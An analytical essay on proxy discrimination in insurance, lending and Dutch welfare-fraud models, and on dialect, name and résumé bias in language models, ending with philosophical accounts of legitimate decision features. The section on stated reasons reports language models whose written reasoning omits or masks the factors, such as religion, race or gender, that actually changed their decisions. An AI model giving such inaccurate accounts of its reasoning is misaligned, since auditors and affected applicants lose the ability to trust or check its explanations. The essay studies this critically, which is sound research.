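The insurance industry replied to ProPublica in 2017, and its main objection applies equally to the newer analysis. In *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (Insurance Journal, 2017), the chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute said the journalists had compared one driver's premium with the losses of all drivers in a zip code. Suppose insurers pay out an average of $200 a year for people who drive a lot and $100 for people who drive a little. Everyone in one zip code drives a lot, and everyone in a mostly minority zip code drives a little. An insurer that would quote a frequent driver $200 in either zip code treats both alike, but its quote is twice the average payout in the minority zip code.

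The objection's logic is correct. ProPublica's similar results for all 44 of its customer profiles don't refute it, because each profile is still a single type of driver. But the objection could explain the gap only if drivers in minority zip codes were cheaper to insure than drivers elsewhere for reasons unrelated to where they live, while the areas themselves were riskier. The public data can't show whether this is true.

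The actuary also pointed out that one company's losses may differ from the state average. ProPublica found a California filing in which Nationwide disclosed its own losses. Using those losses instead of state averages increased the gap at a Nationwide subsidiary from 14% to 21%. This is only one insurer, but the others don't publish such figures, as the journalists complained in *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite 'Errors' in Industry Criticism* (Insurance Journal, 2017).

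The way insurers handle sparse data could also create a gap. In California, an insurer with few claims in a zip code may pool that zip code with its neighbours, so a risky area can be charged its region's lower price. If this happens more often in white areas, people in minority areas will pay more for the same risk, even if no model infers race.

The Illinois data have other weaknesses. The payouts are from 2012 to 2014 but the quotes are from 2017, and minority status is recorded for zip codes rather than individual drivers. A cut-off at 50% also ignores differences among zip codes on the same side of it, a problem Ritov and colleagues raised about comparisons of this kind.

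### Car insurance in England and Wales

In the UK, Citizens Advice's *Discriminatory pricing* estimated that people of colour might be paying £250 a year more for car insurance than White people, which the charity called an "ethnicity penalty". Its later analysis of 20,495 people who had sought debt advice put the difference at £307 after adjusting for gender, age, income and disability, but had no data on claims or location. In Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*, the insurer Direct Line replied that two people of different ethnicities with the same postcode and risk profile would pay the same price. This is true of any model that doesn't use ethnicity as an input, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that postcode or another input acts as a proxy for ethnicity.

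The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK insurers, had much better data. Its December 2025 study by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, covered 6.1 million policies. Insurers don't record customers' ethnicity, so the researchers used the census share of minority residents in areas of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They compared policies with the same *expected claims cost*, the insurer's prediction of what a customer will cost in claims. They also adjusted for age, type of policy and whether the area was urban or rural.

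| City | Minority share of residents | Average premium | Difference left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Without these adjustments, the difference for Luton was almost £300. In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Reynolds gave the FCA's view that risk accounts for the overwhelming majority of the price differences. Reynolds thought the cause of the remainder was probably unknowable, but mentioned motoring convictions, fixed costs and uncertainty about risk as possible causes. Citizens Advice largely accepted the finding. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026), the charity told a parliamentary committee it was disappointed that no action had followed to help people with high insurance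 costs.

The study is good evidence that insurers add little to the price in minority areas beyond the costs they predict, but it doesn't show how they predict those costs, which is where a proxy would operate. In the lending example, an auditor who compared people with the same blind-model score would find no gap.

Barakov and colleagues compared predicted claims with actual ones, although 53% of the actual figures were missing or zero. The two followed broadly the same pattern across areas with different minority shares. But the blind lender would pass this check too, since it predicts a default rate of 0.18 in district D, which matches the actual rate. Its errors appear only when the auditor separates members of A from members of B within the same district. The FCA couldn't do the equivalent without knowing individual customers' ethnicity.

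### Loans

Racial disparities are easier to study in mortgage lending, because US lenders record applicants' race. Fuster and colleagues used mortgage data to compare traditional models of default with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simple simulated credit market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them. The researchers attributed these changes mainly to the models' flexibility, rather than to the models inferring race.

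Flexibility alone can do this. Suppose a third of applicants have low debts, a third medium and a third high, and their default rates are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.12, whatever their race. A model that can only fit a straight line predicts 0.01, 0.06 and 0.11. A flexible model predicts the true rates, which are higher than the straight-line predictions for people with low or high debts and lower for those in the middle. If people of one race are more likely to have low or high debts, the flexible model raises their average predicted default rate, even though race doesn't help predict default once debt is known. To check whether machine learning is also inferring race, an analyst can give race to the simpler model. If machine learning predicts better because it infers race, the simpler model should now do about as well.

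Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US financial technology platform. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned less profit than other loans, which suggests that the platform gave these borrowers relatively favourable prices, the opposite of what critics usually expect. The researchers traced the difference to a model that excluded race and sex and was miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted risks did not match actual ones.

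The platform's model may still have used proxies. The blind lending model underestimates the risk of every member of B, so if the lender charged borrowers exactly the model's predicted losses, loans to B would be less profitable even though the model uses the district as a stand-in for the group.

Gies College of Business (2025) reports a study of US mortgages from 2018 to 2023 that compared approval rates, interest rates and charges at five types of lender, including large banks, credit unions and financial technology firms. Some disadvantages for minority borrowers persisted at every type of lender. This kind of comparison can show where disparities exist, but not which features of the lenders' models produce them.

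*Educational Redlining*, a report by the advocacy group Student Borrower Protection Center, compared the lending platform Upstart's rates for applicants with identical credit profiles but different types of college, including colleges that serve many Hispanic students. If rates differ in such a test, the college must affect the price. But the test can't show whether the college predicts repayment among students of the same ethnicity or is useful only as a sign of ethnicity.

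### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code from the city, along with training data that officials had disclosed by accident. The model's 315 inputs included age and gender. They did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, but about 20 concerned language.

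The journalists ran two tests on each input. First, they compared the scores of real people with and without a characteristic. Then they copied the data and gave everyone the same value for that characteristic, leaving the rest of each record unchanged. Lighthouse Reports found that the two tests could give very different results. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among high-risk people as in the data overall, but changing only parenthood produced a factor of just 1.09, so most of the disparity came from other features that parents tend to share. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender produced a difference of almost 0.02, because other features partly offset the effect of gender.

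Language had a much larger effect. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. This is clear evidence that language influenced the model, but the evidence that language reveals origin is less direct. Nationally, 51% of people on municipal benefits had a non-Western migration background, but Rotterdam refused to provide its own figures.

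The city also withheld the records of who had committed fraud, so the journalists couldn't check whether speaking poor Dutch predicted fraud among people of the same origin. Even with the records, they might not have been able to tell, because some past investigations had targeted particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud.

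Rotterdam had written code to test the model for unequal effects but never used it. The city changed which variables the model used four times before suspending it in 2021. It eventually agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy. The city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, records that officials then tried to build a replacement but gave up because they couldn't rule out that information such as language skills would be linked to nationality or origin.

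### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 features to identify welfare applications that needed investigation, and none of them explicitly recorded gender, ethnicity or nationality. The city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators checked the results without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained totals for each group, including these:

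| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first two measures but Dutch applicants on the third, since flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

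Developers tried to reduce the gap by keeping the features and reweighting the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and they did the reverse among those who had not needed it. The difference in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the difference between parents and non-parents grew.

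The city then used the adjusted model on real applications from June to August 2023. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, without being noticeably better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The increase may be partly because over half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it is less clear why the bias reversed.

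Amsterdam shelved the project in November 2023, and accounts of the reason differ. Lighthouse Reports emphasises the poor results, while openresearch.amsterdam reports positive results on the pilot's chosen measures and attributes the decision to the city council. The council shared the concerns of an advisory body representing welfare recipients, which had objected to the use of personal data and to specific variables.

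### What data would have shown proxy use?

| Audit | What it established | What the auditors lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois car insurance | Higher prices in minority areas with the same average payouts | Insurers' own losses and pricing formulas, drivers' race |
| English and Welsh car insurance | A gap that nearly disappears at the same predicted cost | Customers' ethnicity, the models behind the predictions |
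| Rotterdam welfare | A large effect of language on risk scores | Fraud records, recipients' origin |
| Amsterdam welfare | Unequal errors from a model without nationality | The contribution of each feature to the gap |

The Rotterdam investigation provides the strongest evidence of proxy use, because the journalists could run the model and change its inputs. But they couldn't determine how much of the weight on language came from language predicting fraud by itself and how much came from it standing in for origin. As in the lending example, that requires a second model, fitted to reliable outcomes with each person's origin as an input.

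Smart Check was an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from individual features and sometimes pairs of them. Amsterdam could have used the data it already had to average those contributions for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. This would have shown which features produced the difference in scores, but not whether their weights were justified.

In the UK, different organisations hold the missing information. Citizens Advice had the ethnicity of individual customers but no claims data, while the FCA had claims data but only the ethnic mix of each area. If a trusted body linked ethnicity and claims records for enough people, it could check whether White customers in places like Luton cost insurers less than neighbours of other ethnicities with the same predicted cost. If so, the insurers' models would be making the same kind of error as the blind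 lender makes about members of A in district D.

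## What changes when the model reads text?

The lender in the example could delete the district because it was a separate entry in each applicant's record. Free text is not divided into such entries. A *language model* learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. An employer can screen applicants by giving the model a job description and a résumé and asking for a score. Anything in the résumé can affect that score, and names, dialect, schools, clubs and career gaps can all carry information about race or sex. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* cites a 2025 complaint against Sirius XM alleging that an AI hiring tool disproportionately excluded African American applicants by using schools, employment history and zip codes.

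The problem also has a different source. The blind lending model put extra weight on the district because group membership helped to predict default in its training data. A general-purpose language model usually hasn't been fitted to any record of who did well in a job. Its associations come from its training text, which contains stereotypes, and from later training meant to suppress them. The omitted-variable formula therefore can't predict how large an effect will be, or even which group it will favour. But text makes it easier for an auditor to change a name or a sentence, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes.

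### Dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers adapted a technique in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave the models tweets in African American English and the same tweets translated into standard American English, with no mention of race, and compared how likely each model was to describe the writers with particular adjectives.

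The models described writers of African American English with adjectives more negative than the stereotypes about African Americans recorded in any human study, including one from 1933. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, most of the models gave more positive descriptions than any human study had recorded. The models also matched writers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where a single text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

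Larger models showed less prejudice when asked directly about African Americans but more when responding to text in African American English. Training on human feedback improved the direct answers but had no clear effect on responses to the dialect. Tests with other dialects and with random errors showed that a reaction to unusual English alone did not explain the results.

The trials were artificial and the models are now old, but later work has found similar patterns. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. Even when the models rated each tweet separately, the standard English versions got higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. Most gaps were small or moderate. When the models saw both versions together,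 the gaps usually grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3.

That comparison resembles ranking job applicants, but the two tweets had the same meaning and differed only in dialect. Real applicants also differ in what they say, so dialect may have a smaller effect on how they are ranked.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often widened the gap in side-by-side ratings, and they present this as contrary to the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, whereas Kondapally and colleagues added a label to a tweet that was still in dialect.

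A replication by Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, compared 15 sentences in African American English with their standard English versions. When choosing from a fixed list of adjectives, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked "lazy" for 10 of the African American English sentences and 3 of the standard English ones. It had the largest overall gap of the three models tested, and Phi-4 Mini had the smallest. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably, some pairs differ by a single letter, and another language model scored the bias.

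The problem also occurs in German. The models in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) included GPT-5 Mini. Every system in the study reproduced stereotypes about dialect speakers, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025).

### Names and hiring decisions

Audits that vary names have found effects in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models the same résumés with names associated with different races and sexes. Differences in interview rates were minimal when the prompt was simple and included an instruction not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates,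 the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, despite the same instructions against bias. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

The direction of a language model's bias can therefore depend on the cue, so it is too simple to call the model biased for or against a group. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers train models to avoid overt racism but don't usually include examples about dialect. This might explain why a name and a dialect associated with the same group have different effects, but not why models would go as far as favouring Black candidates.

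*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage paper, reports that a model matching freelancers to projects gave minimal weight to gender and ethnicity. But Karvonen and Marks found that small changes to the prompt could create a gap, so a reassuring result for one task is weak evidence about another.

### What the stated reasons leave out

Many language models write out their reasoning before deciding, so an employer might hope to find proxies by reading it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program uses a language model to suggest facts that might affect a decision, then writes two versions of each application, one with the fact and one without. If a fact makes no difference, random variation should change about as many decisions from yes to no as from no to yes.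 The program reports a hidden influence if the changes go mostly one way and the reasoning cites the fact in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 2,500 loan applications with and without a sentence about the applicant belonging to a minority religion. Its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher with the sentence. Where the decision changed, it cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

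The hidden effects of race and gender in hiring were about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and Black candidates. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured candidates with better Spanish by 4 points. Spanish may be a useful skill, a sign of ethnicity or both, and Arcuschin and colleagues don't treat every influence they find as unfair. Their list also omits influences that models did cite. Across the three tasks, this rule excluded 83% of the combinations of model and fact with no reported hidden effect, so a fact may have influenced a model even if it isn't on the list.

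Karvonen and Marks likewise found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that varied with race and gender. An auditor who wants to know whether a cue matters has to change it and compare the decisions.

### Separating qualifications from names

Changing only the name on a résumé shows whether the name affects the score, but not how much of the gap between men's and women's scores comes from differences in their education and experience, because those stay the same. To study both effects, Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, created 60,884 synthetic résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

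Each résumé starts from a real worker aged 18 to 44 in a US census survey, which supplies gender, race, age, state and education. A second survey provides a realistic number of years of experience. The first name comes from records of baby names by sex and year, and the surname from census figures by race. Fixed rules turn this information into a résumé with invented schools and employers. The résumés therefore preserve many of the correlations found among real workers, but lack details such as dialect or a well-known women's college.

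Four language models scored the résumés as text from 0 to 100. Four vision-language models, which also accept images, scored them as pictures, with and without an artificial photograph of the applicant. Yu and colleagues used path-specific effects to divide the influence of gender or race into three parts: a direct effect, an effect through education and experience, which they call "business necessity", and an effect through name and address, which they call "redlining". They describe their choice of which features belong in each category as "one plausible operationalization".

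Five occupations, three formats, two sensitive attributes and four models for each format made 120 cases. Some fit several of the patterns below, and others fit none.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé has no photograph and doesn't state gender or race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel, leaving no detectable total effect | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through education and experience only | 6 of 120 |
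| Effect through name and address only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both routes | 53 of 120 |

Two of the cancellations involve gender and text résumés. The figures are points on the 100-point scale, and positive numbers favour men.

| Model and occupation | Direct | Education and experience | Name and address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.881 | +1.625 | −0.778 | −0.034 |
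| Mistral-7B, construction labourers | −2.429 | +0.242 | +2.428 | +0.241 |

An auditor who looked only at the totals would find no clear effect of gender in either case. The direct effects need careful interpretation, because a model that receives only text can respond to gender only through something in the text, usually the name. Yu and colleagues explain these effects as models inferring gender or race from details such as names and education. But by their own definitions, any influence of the name should count under the name-and-address route.

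Part of the explanation may be that their analysis uses less detail than the models receive. It sorts first names into broad categories (such as typically male, typically female and neutral) and states into four regions. If a model responds to differences between names in the same category, the analysis can count that response as a direct effect. Direct and indirect effects are also hard to separate because few men have typically female names. Estimates for such rare combinations can produce large effects in opposite directions.

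For GPT-4o-mini, the direct effect and the name-and-address effect add up to −1.659, which still almost cancels the +1.625 from education and experience. On average, the model gave men more credit for their qualifications and women more for everything else. For Mistral, the same two effects add up to −0.001, so there is nothing left to cancel. The GPT-4o-mini result is therefore much better evidence that a small total can hide larger effects. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested their method on models with a known bias, a test that would show how often it divides effects correctly.

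Photographs made the direct effect noticeably larger in 8 of 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, InternVL2-8B's scores for construction labourers, the direct effect in favour of men rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points. This result is easier to interpret because a photograph indicates gender independently of the name. But the generated photographs may also differ in ways the researchers didn't control, such as hairstyle.

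### Removing cues from the text or the model

Deleting names from résumés leaves other cues to an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added a line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). That line alone produced racial gaps. An employer could delete colleges too, but would lose information about education, and removing dialect would mean rewriting the applicant's words.

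Another approach is to train the model to ignore the cue. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. The gap shrank for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the results for side-by-side ratings were inconsistent. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that their gaps grew.

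Telling the model to be fair can help, but the effect depends on the wording and the model. Ullasci and colleagues found that instructions to reason step by step about linguistic bias worked well for Claude Haiku. They reduced bias in all three models they tested by having one model write an answer, a second criticise it and a third revise it.

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers collected activations from invented examples that differed in race or gender and averaged them for each group. After rescaling, the difference between the averages gives a direction u, of length 1, that represents the attribute. They then replaced each activation v with

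v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Every applicant then has the same position along the direction, much as every applicant gets the same group weights in the neutralised lending model.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gaps produced by college affiliation. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but the edit came from examples unrelated to those colleges, so this reduction is evidence that the models were responding to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

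Earlier attempts were less successful. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan roughly halved bias by erasing racial information from two smaller models, but that the edits worked poorly with differently worded prompts. Such edits also require access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models as an online service don't normally provide.

### Causally fair generation

Language models also write records of invented people, which organisations use to test software without exposing real data. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (October 2026), Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko proposed a way to control how a sensitive attribute affects such records. In their main example, an analyst asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment and salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary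 but keep the effects that pass through education.

The method first uses survey data to estimate how these characteristics vary together in the population. It then needs a causal graph, which can come from an existing collection or be suggested by a language model. The analyst chooses which effects to remove and which routes to exempt, and a program adjusts the survey records accordingly, working from causes to effects. Like the audit by Adler and colleagues, it preserves people's ranks within their group, but it can give women the values of equally ranked men instead of a midpoint between the two. Finally, the program draws a set of characteristics from the adjusted data, and the language model writes a story using them.

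The analyst can't always choose the exemptions independently. Sex affects education and education affects employment, so if the analyst exempts employment, the simplest way to ensure that the program can calculate the remaining effects is to exempt education too.

The method also works in reverse, such as when a user supplies a person's salary and asks for their sex. If the analyst has removed all effects of sex, the answer depends only on background characteristics such as age, not on the salary.

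Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models, three US surveys and an artificial population. When they removed all effects, the remaining gap between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. Exempting education left a larger gap, as intended. The four models gave similar results, as expected, because the characteristics come from the adjusted data and the models only put them into words.

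For the same reason, the method doesn't make a language model a fairer judge of real applicants. The method also depends on representative survey data and a credible causal graph. Okanović and colleagues warn that the stories may still contain stereotypes. A story could give a woman the same job and salary as a comparable man but describe her differently.

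## Which correlated features are legitimate grounds for a decision?

The lender can split the district's coefficient into its own relation to default (0.05) and its use as a stand-in for the group (0.06), but must still judge whether either part is a good reason to charge someone more. Modellers make the same kind of judgement when they label a variable as resolving, as do auditors when they decide which features are allowed to explain a gap.

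People who defend such judgements usually appeal to one of five things: how well a feature predicts the target, whether it helps cause the target, whether people are responsible for it, whether using it compounds an earlier wrong, and how using it affects inequality between groups.

### Predictive relevance

On the simplest view, a feature is a legitimate ground for a decision if it improves the prediction of something the decision-maker may reasonably want to predict. A lender, for example, needs to get its money back, and if its forecasts are poor, careful borrowers end up paying for other people's defaults. Insurers apply this view as *actuarial fairness*, which means that a customer's premium should match their expected losses as closely as possible. Kassam and Marino (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* that under this standard the cause of the risk doesn't matter, and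 a correlation is enough even if nobody understands it. Decision-makers can use data to check whether a feature qualifies, which leaves little room for favouritism.

The view also excludes some features that seem relevant because the data reflect discrimination. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, describes managers who underrate women's work. A feature associated with being a woman would then predict low ratings but not poor work, so an employer who wants good workers would have no reason to use it.

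But race itself can pass the test. In the lending example, a model that used only the group would have an average squared error of 0.0004, a quarter of the blind model's 0.0016. If only prediction mattered, the lender should ask about the group before the district. Hellman points out that race and sex often help to predict things that banks and employers understandably want to know, and that the law restricts their use even then.

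Those who defend prediction as the test can reply that society has ruled out race and sex for special reasons, and that prediction should decide whether any other feature is used. A lender whose model is blind to race and sex does roughly this in practice. However, the special reason can't be that race fails to predict. If the reason is that people don't choose their race, or that past exclusion explains the correlation, it may also apply to a borrower's district. Prediction is more convincing as a minimum requirement, because using a feature that doesn't improve the forecast has no benefit to weigh against the harm.

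### Explanatory relevance

*Discrimination and AI in insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Dutch insurers charged drivers more if their house number included a letter, such as 10A or 40B. The insurers may have had claims data to support this, but a driver could reasonably ask what the letter has to do with accidents. On the explanatory view, a feature is legitimate only if some mechanism connects it to the target. Debt meets this condition, because a borrower who owes a lot elsewhere has less money left each month to repay the loan.

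Requiring a mechanism has practical benefits, because a correlation that nobody can explain may vanish when circumstances change, and customers can't easily dispute it or do anything about it. The requirement also gives a clear answer in the lending example. If living in D really makes people more likely to default, the lender may count the district's own 0.05 but not the extra 0.06, which is also what neutralising produces.

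A feature can have an explanation and still be an uncomfortable basis for a price. Some car insurers, for example, use credit scores to set premiums, and Kassam and Marino mention two possible explanations for why the scores correlate with claims. One is that careful people both manage their money and drive well, so the score is a sign of carefulness. The other is that poor people tend to file more claims because they can't absorb small losses. If the explanation is poverty, the insurer is charging people more for being poor.

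The difficulty is greatest when past exclusion is part of the mechanism. If lenders' past avoidance of D lowered the value of its homes, residents who lose their jobs have less to sell or borrow against and are more likely to default. Defenders of the explanatory view can reply that the loan will go unpaid regardless of who made the district poor, and that repairing the damage is the government's job. This is a good reply to the charge that the lender misjudges the district's residents, but it doesn't justify making them bear the effects of that exclusion until the government repairs the damage.

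### Responsibility

Kassam and Marino describe a common contrast between people with convictions for drunk driving and people born with a certain gene. Charging the drivers higher insurance premiums seems fair because they could have acted differently, but charging people more for a gene they can't control does not. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) connects this idea to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should bear the consequences of their voluntary choices but not of circumstances they didn't choose. Higher premiums can also encourage people to make better choices, but they can't change a person's genes.

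Few of the features that lenders use are entirely chosen or entirely unchosen. People choose where to live, but only among places they can afford and where landlords will accept them. Income depends on effort, but also on schooling, health and luck. An inherited illness is not chosen, but joining a support group for it is, and an insurer that may charge people more for joining can in effect charge them for the illness.

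One reply is that responsibility comes in degrees, and that we should compare people only with others who had similar options. Someone who could have afforded to live elsewhere is more responsible for living in D than someone who couldn't. This seems right in principle, but a lender would have to find out where else each applicant could have lived, and most applicants would probably prefer to give only their address.

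For some decisions, whether people control a feature also seems to be the wrong test. A hospital may turn down a would-be surgeon who never had the chance to train. An employer generally shouldn't hold people's religion against them, even though they can change it. Holding people responsible for what they control is more plausible as a principle for sharing costs, as in insurance, than for choosing who should do a job.

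### Compounding injustice

In 1969 a US appeals court stopped a company from using a seniority system that kept African-American workers out of its better-paid jobs. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, draws on that case to argue for a general duty not to compound earlier injustices. In Hellman's 2020 account, decision-makers do this when they take an injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and so make the harm to its victim worse. She gives three examples:

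- Amy is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that charges her more for this reason adds a financial harm to the physical one.
- Aliyah lacks the skills that employers want because her school got less than its fair share of resources. An employer rejects her for her poor skills.
- Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him. A lender stops using income and turns to credit history, health and marital status, but the discrimination may have affected all three.

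Darnell's case matters most for proxies. Replacing a suspect feature with others may achieve little if the same wrong lies behind them.

Hellman treats compounding an injustice as a reason against a decision, but one that other reasons can outweigh. For example, people may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's behaviour stems from abuse they once suffered. She thinks the reason is strong enough that the insurer shouldn't charge Amy more. In hiring, she allows that it may help only candidates who fall slightly short of their competitors.

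Critics may worry that this principle condemns too much. Discrimination and unequal schooling affect income, savings, health and credit, so a lender would have some reason to avoid almost everything in its files. Hellman can reply that this reason is stronger for some features than for others, depending partly on how likely injustice is to have produced the correlation. She also wants developers to search for features that predict well and are less affected by past injustice. On this reading, the principle ranks features instead of banning them. But ranking them requires estimating how much of each correlation injustice explains, and data alone rarely settle such causal claims. Hellman answers that decision-makers have to rely on the best evidence they have.

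She leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. Her example is a prisoner who grew up in a family where crime was common and whose chance of parole falls because family criminality predicts reoffending. If they should, her view moves closer to the one based on responsibility.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Eidelson argues that Amy's case troubles us partly because the insurer burdens someone who is already badly off, and partly because profiting from a wrong can look like accepting it. Neither concern applies to every decision that depends on the effects of a wrong.

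Eidelson imagines a state that gives prisoners a personality test before deciding on early release. One prisoner does badly because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The state would find the test just as useful in a world without child abuse, so it isn't exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. Similarly, criminal records would predict reoffending and work histories would predict job performance even in a society without earlier injustice.

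Hellman replies, in a passage Eidelson quotes, that their intuitions may differ. Still, it is useful to ask whether a feature would help the decision-maker if the injustice had never happened. If exclusion explains both why members of B default more often and why they live in D, the district's extra 0.06 would disappear in a town without that history. The 0.05 might remain, for instance if many residents work in a declining industry.

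### Effects on inequality

Eidelson objects to many of the same decisions as Hellman, but because of their consequences. Inequality does more damage when it follows lines of race or sex, regardless of how it began. When employers expect less of a group, they hire fewer of its members. Those members then have less reason to acquire skills, which makes the expectation come true. And where people's friends and neighbours mostly belong to the same group, one person's setback also reduces the opportunities of those around them.

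On this view, perfect predictions would not remove the problem, because people who have had fewer opportunities will often actually be less qualified. Imperfect predictions make the problem worse because a model is more likely to overlook the strongest candidates from a disadvantaged group, who tend to have less in common with past high performers.

Kassam and Marino reach a similar conclusion from structural theories of racism, which locate it in institutions and unequal power instead of individual intentions. They consider the use of an algorithm racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification. They object to credit scores in car insurance because Black Americans tend to be poorer, poorer people tend to have worse scores, and the resulting higher premiums make them poorer still. An account based on effects also covers cases that Hellman's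 principle misses, such as a minimum height for prison guards, which excludes more women than men although no earlier injustice made women shorter.

Closing gaps can have absurd results, though, if it is the only aim. If the lender deletes the district, every applicant scores above the cut-off of 0.12, so the gap disappears because nobody gets a loan. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen raises this problem, known as the levelling-down objection, against the idea that indirect discrimination is unjust in itself. Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that justice is about individuals, whereas group averages ignore how benefits and harms are distributed within each group.

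Kassam and Marino can answer that they want less stratification, not equal refusal rates, and that refusing everyone might hurt the poorer group more. Eidelson likewise accepts that a bank may be right to keep strict mortgage criteria if looser ones would lead many more Black borrowers into foreclosure or bankruptcy. These answers avoid the absurd results, but they require anyone judging a feature to forecast what will happen to the people affected.

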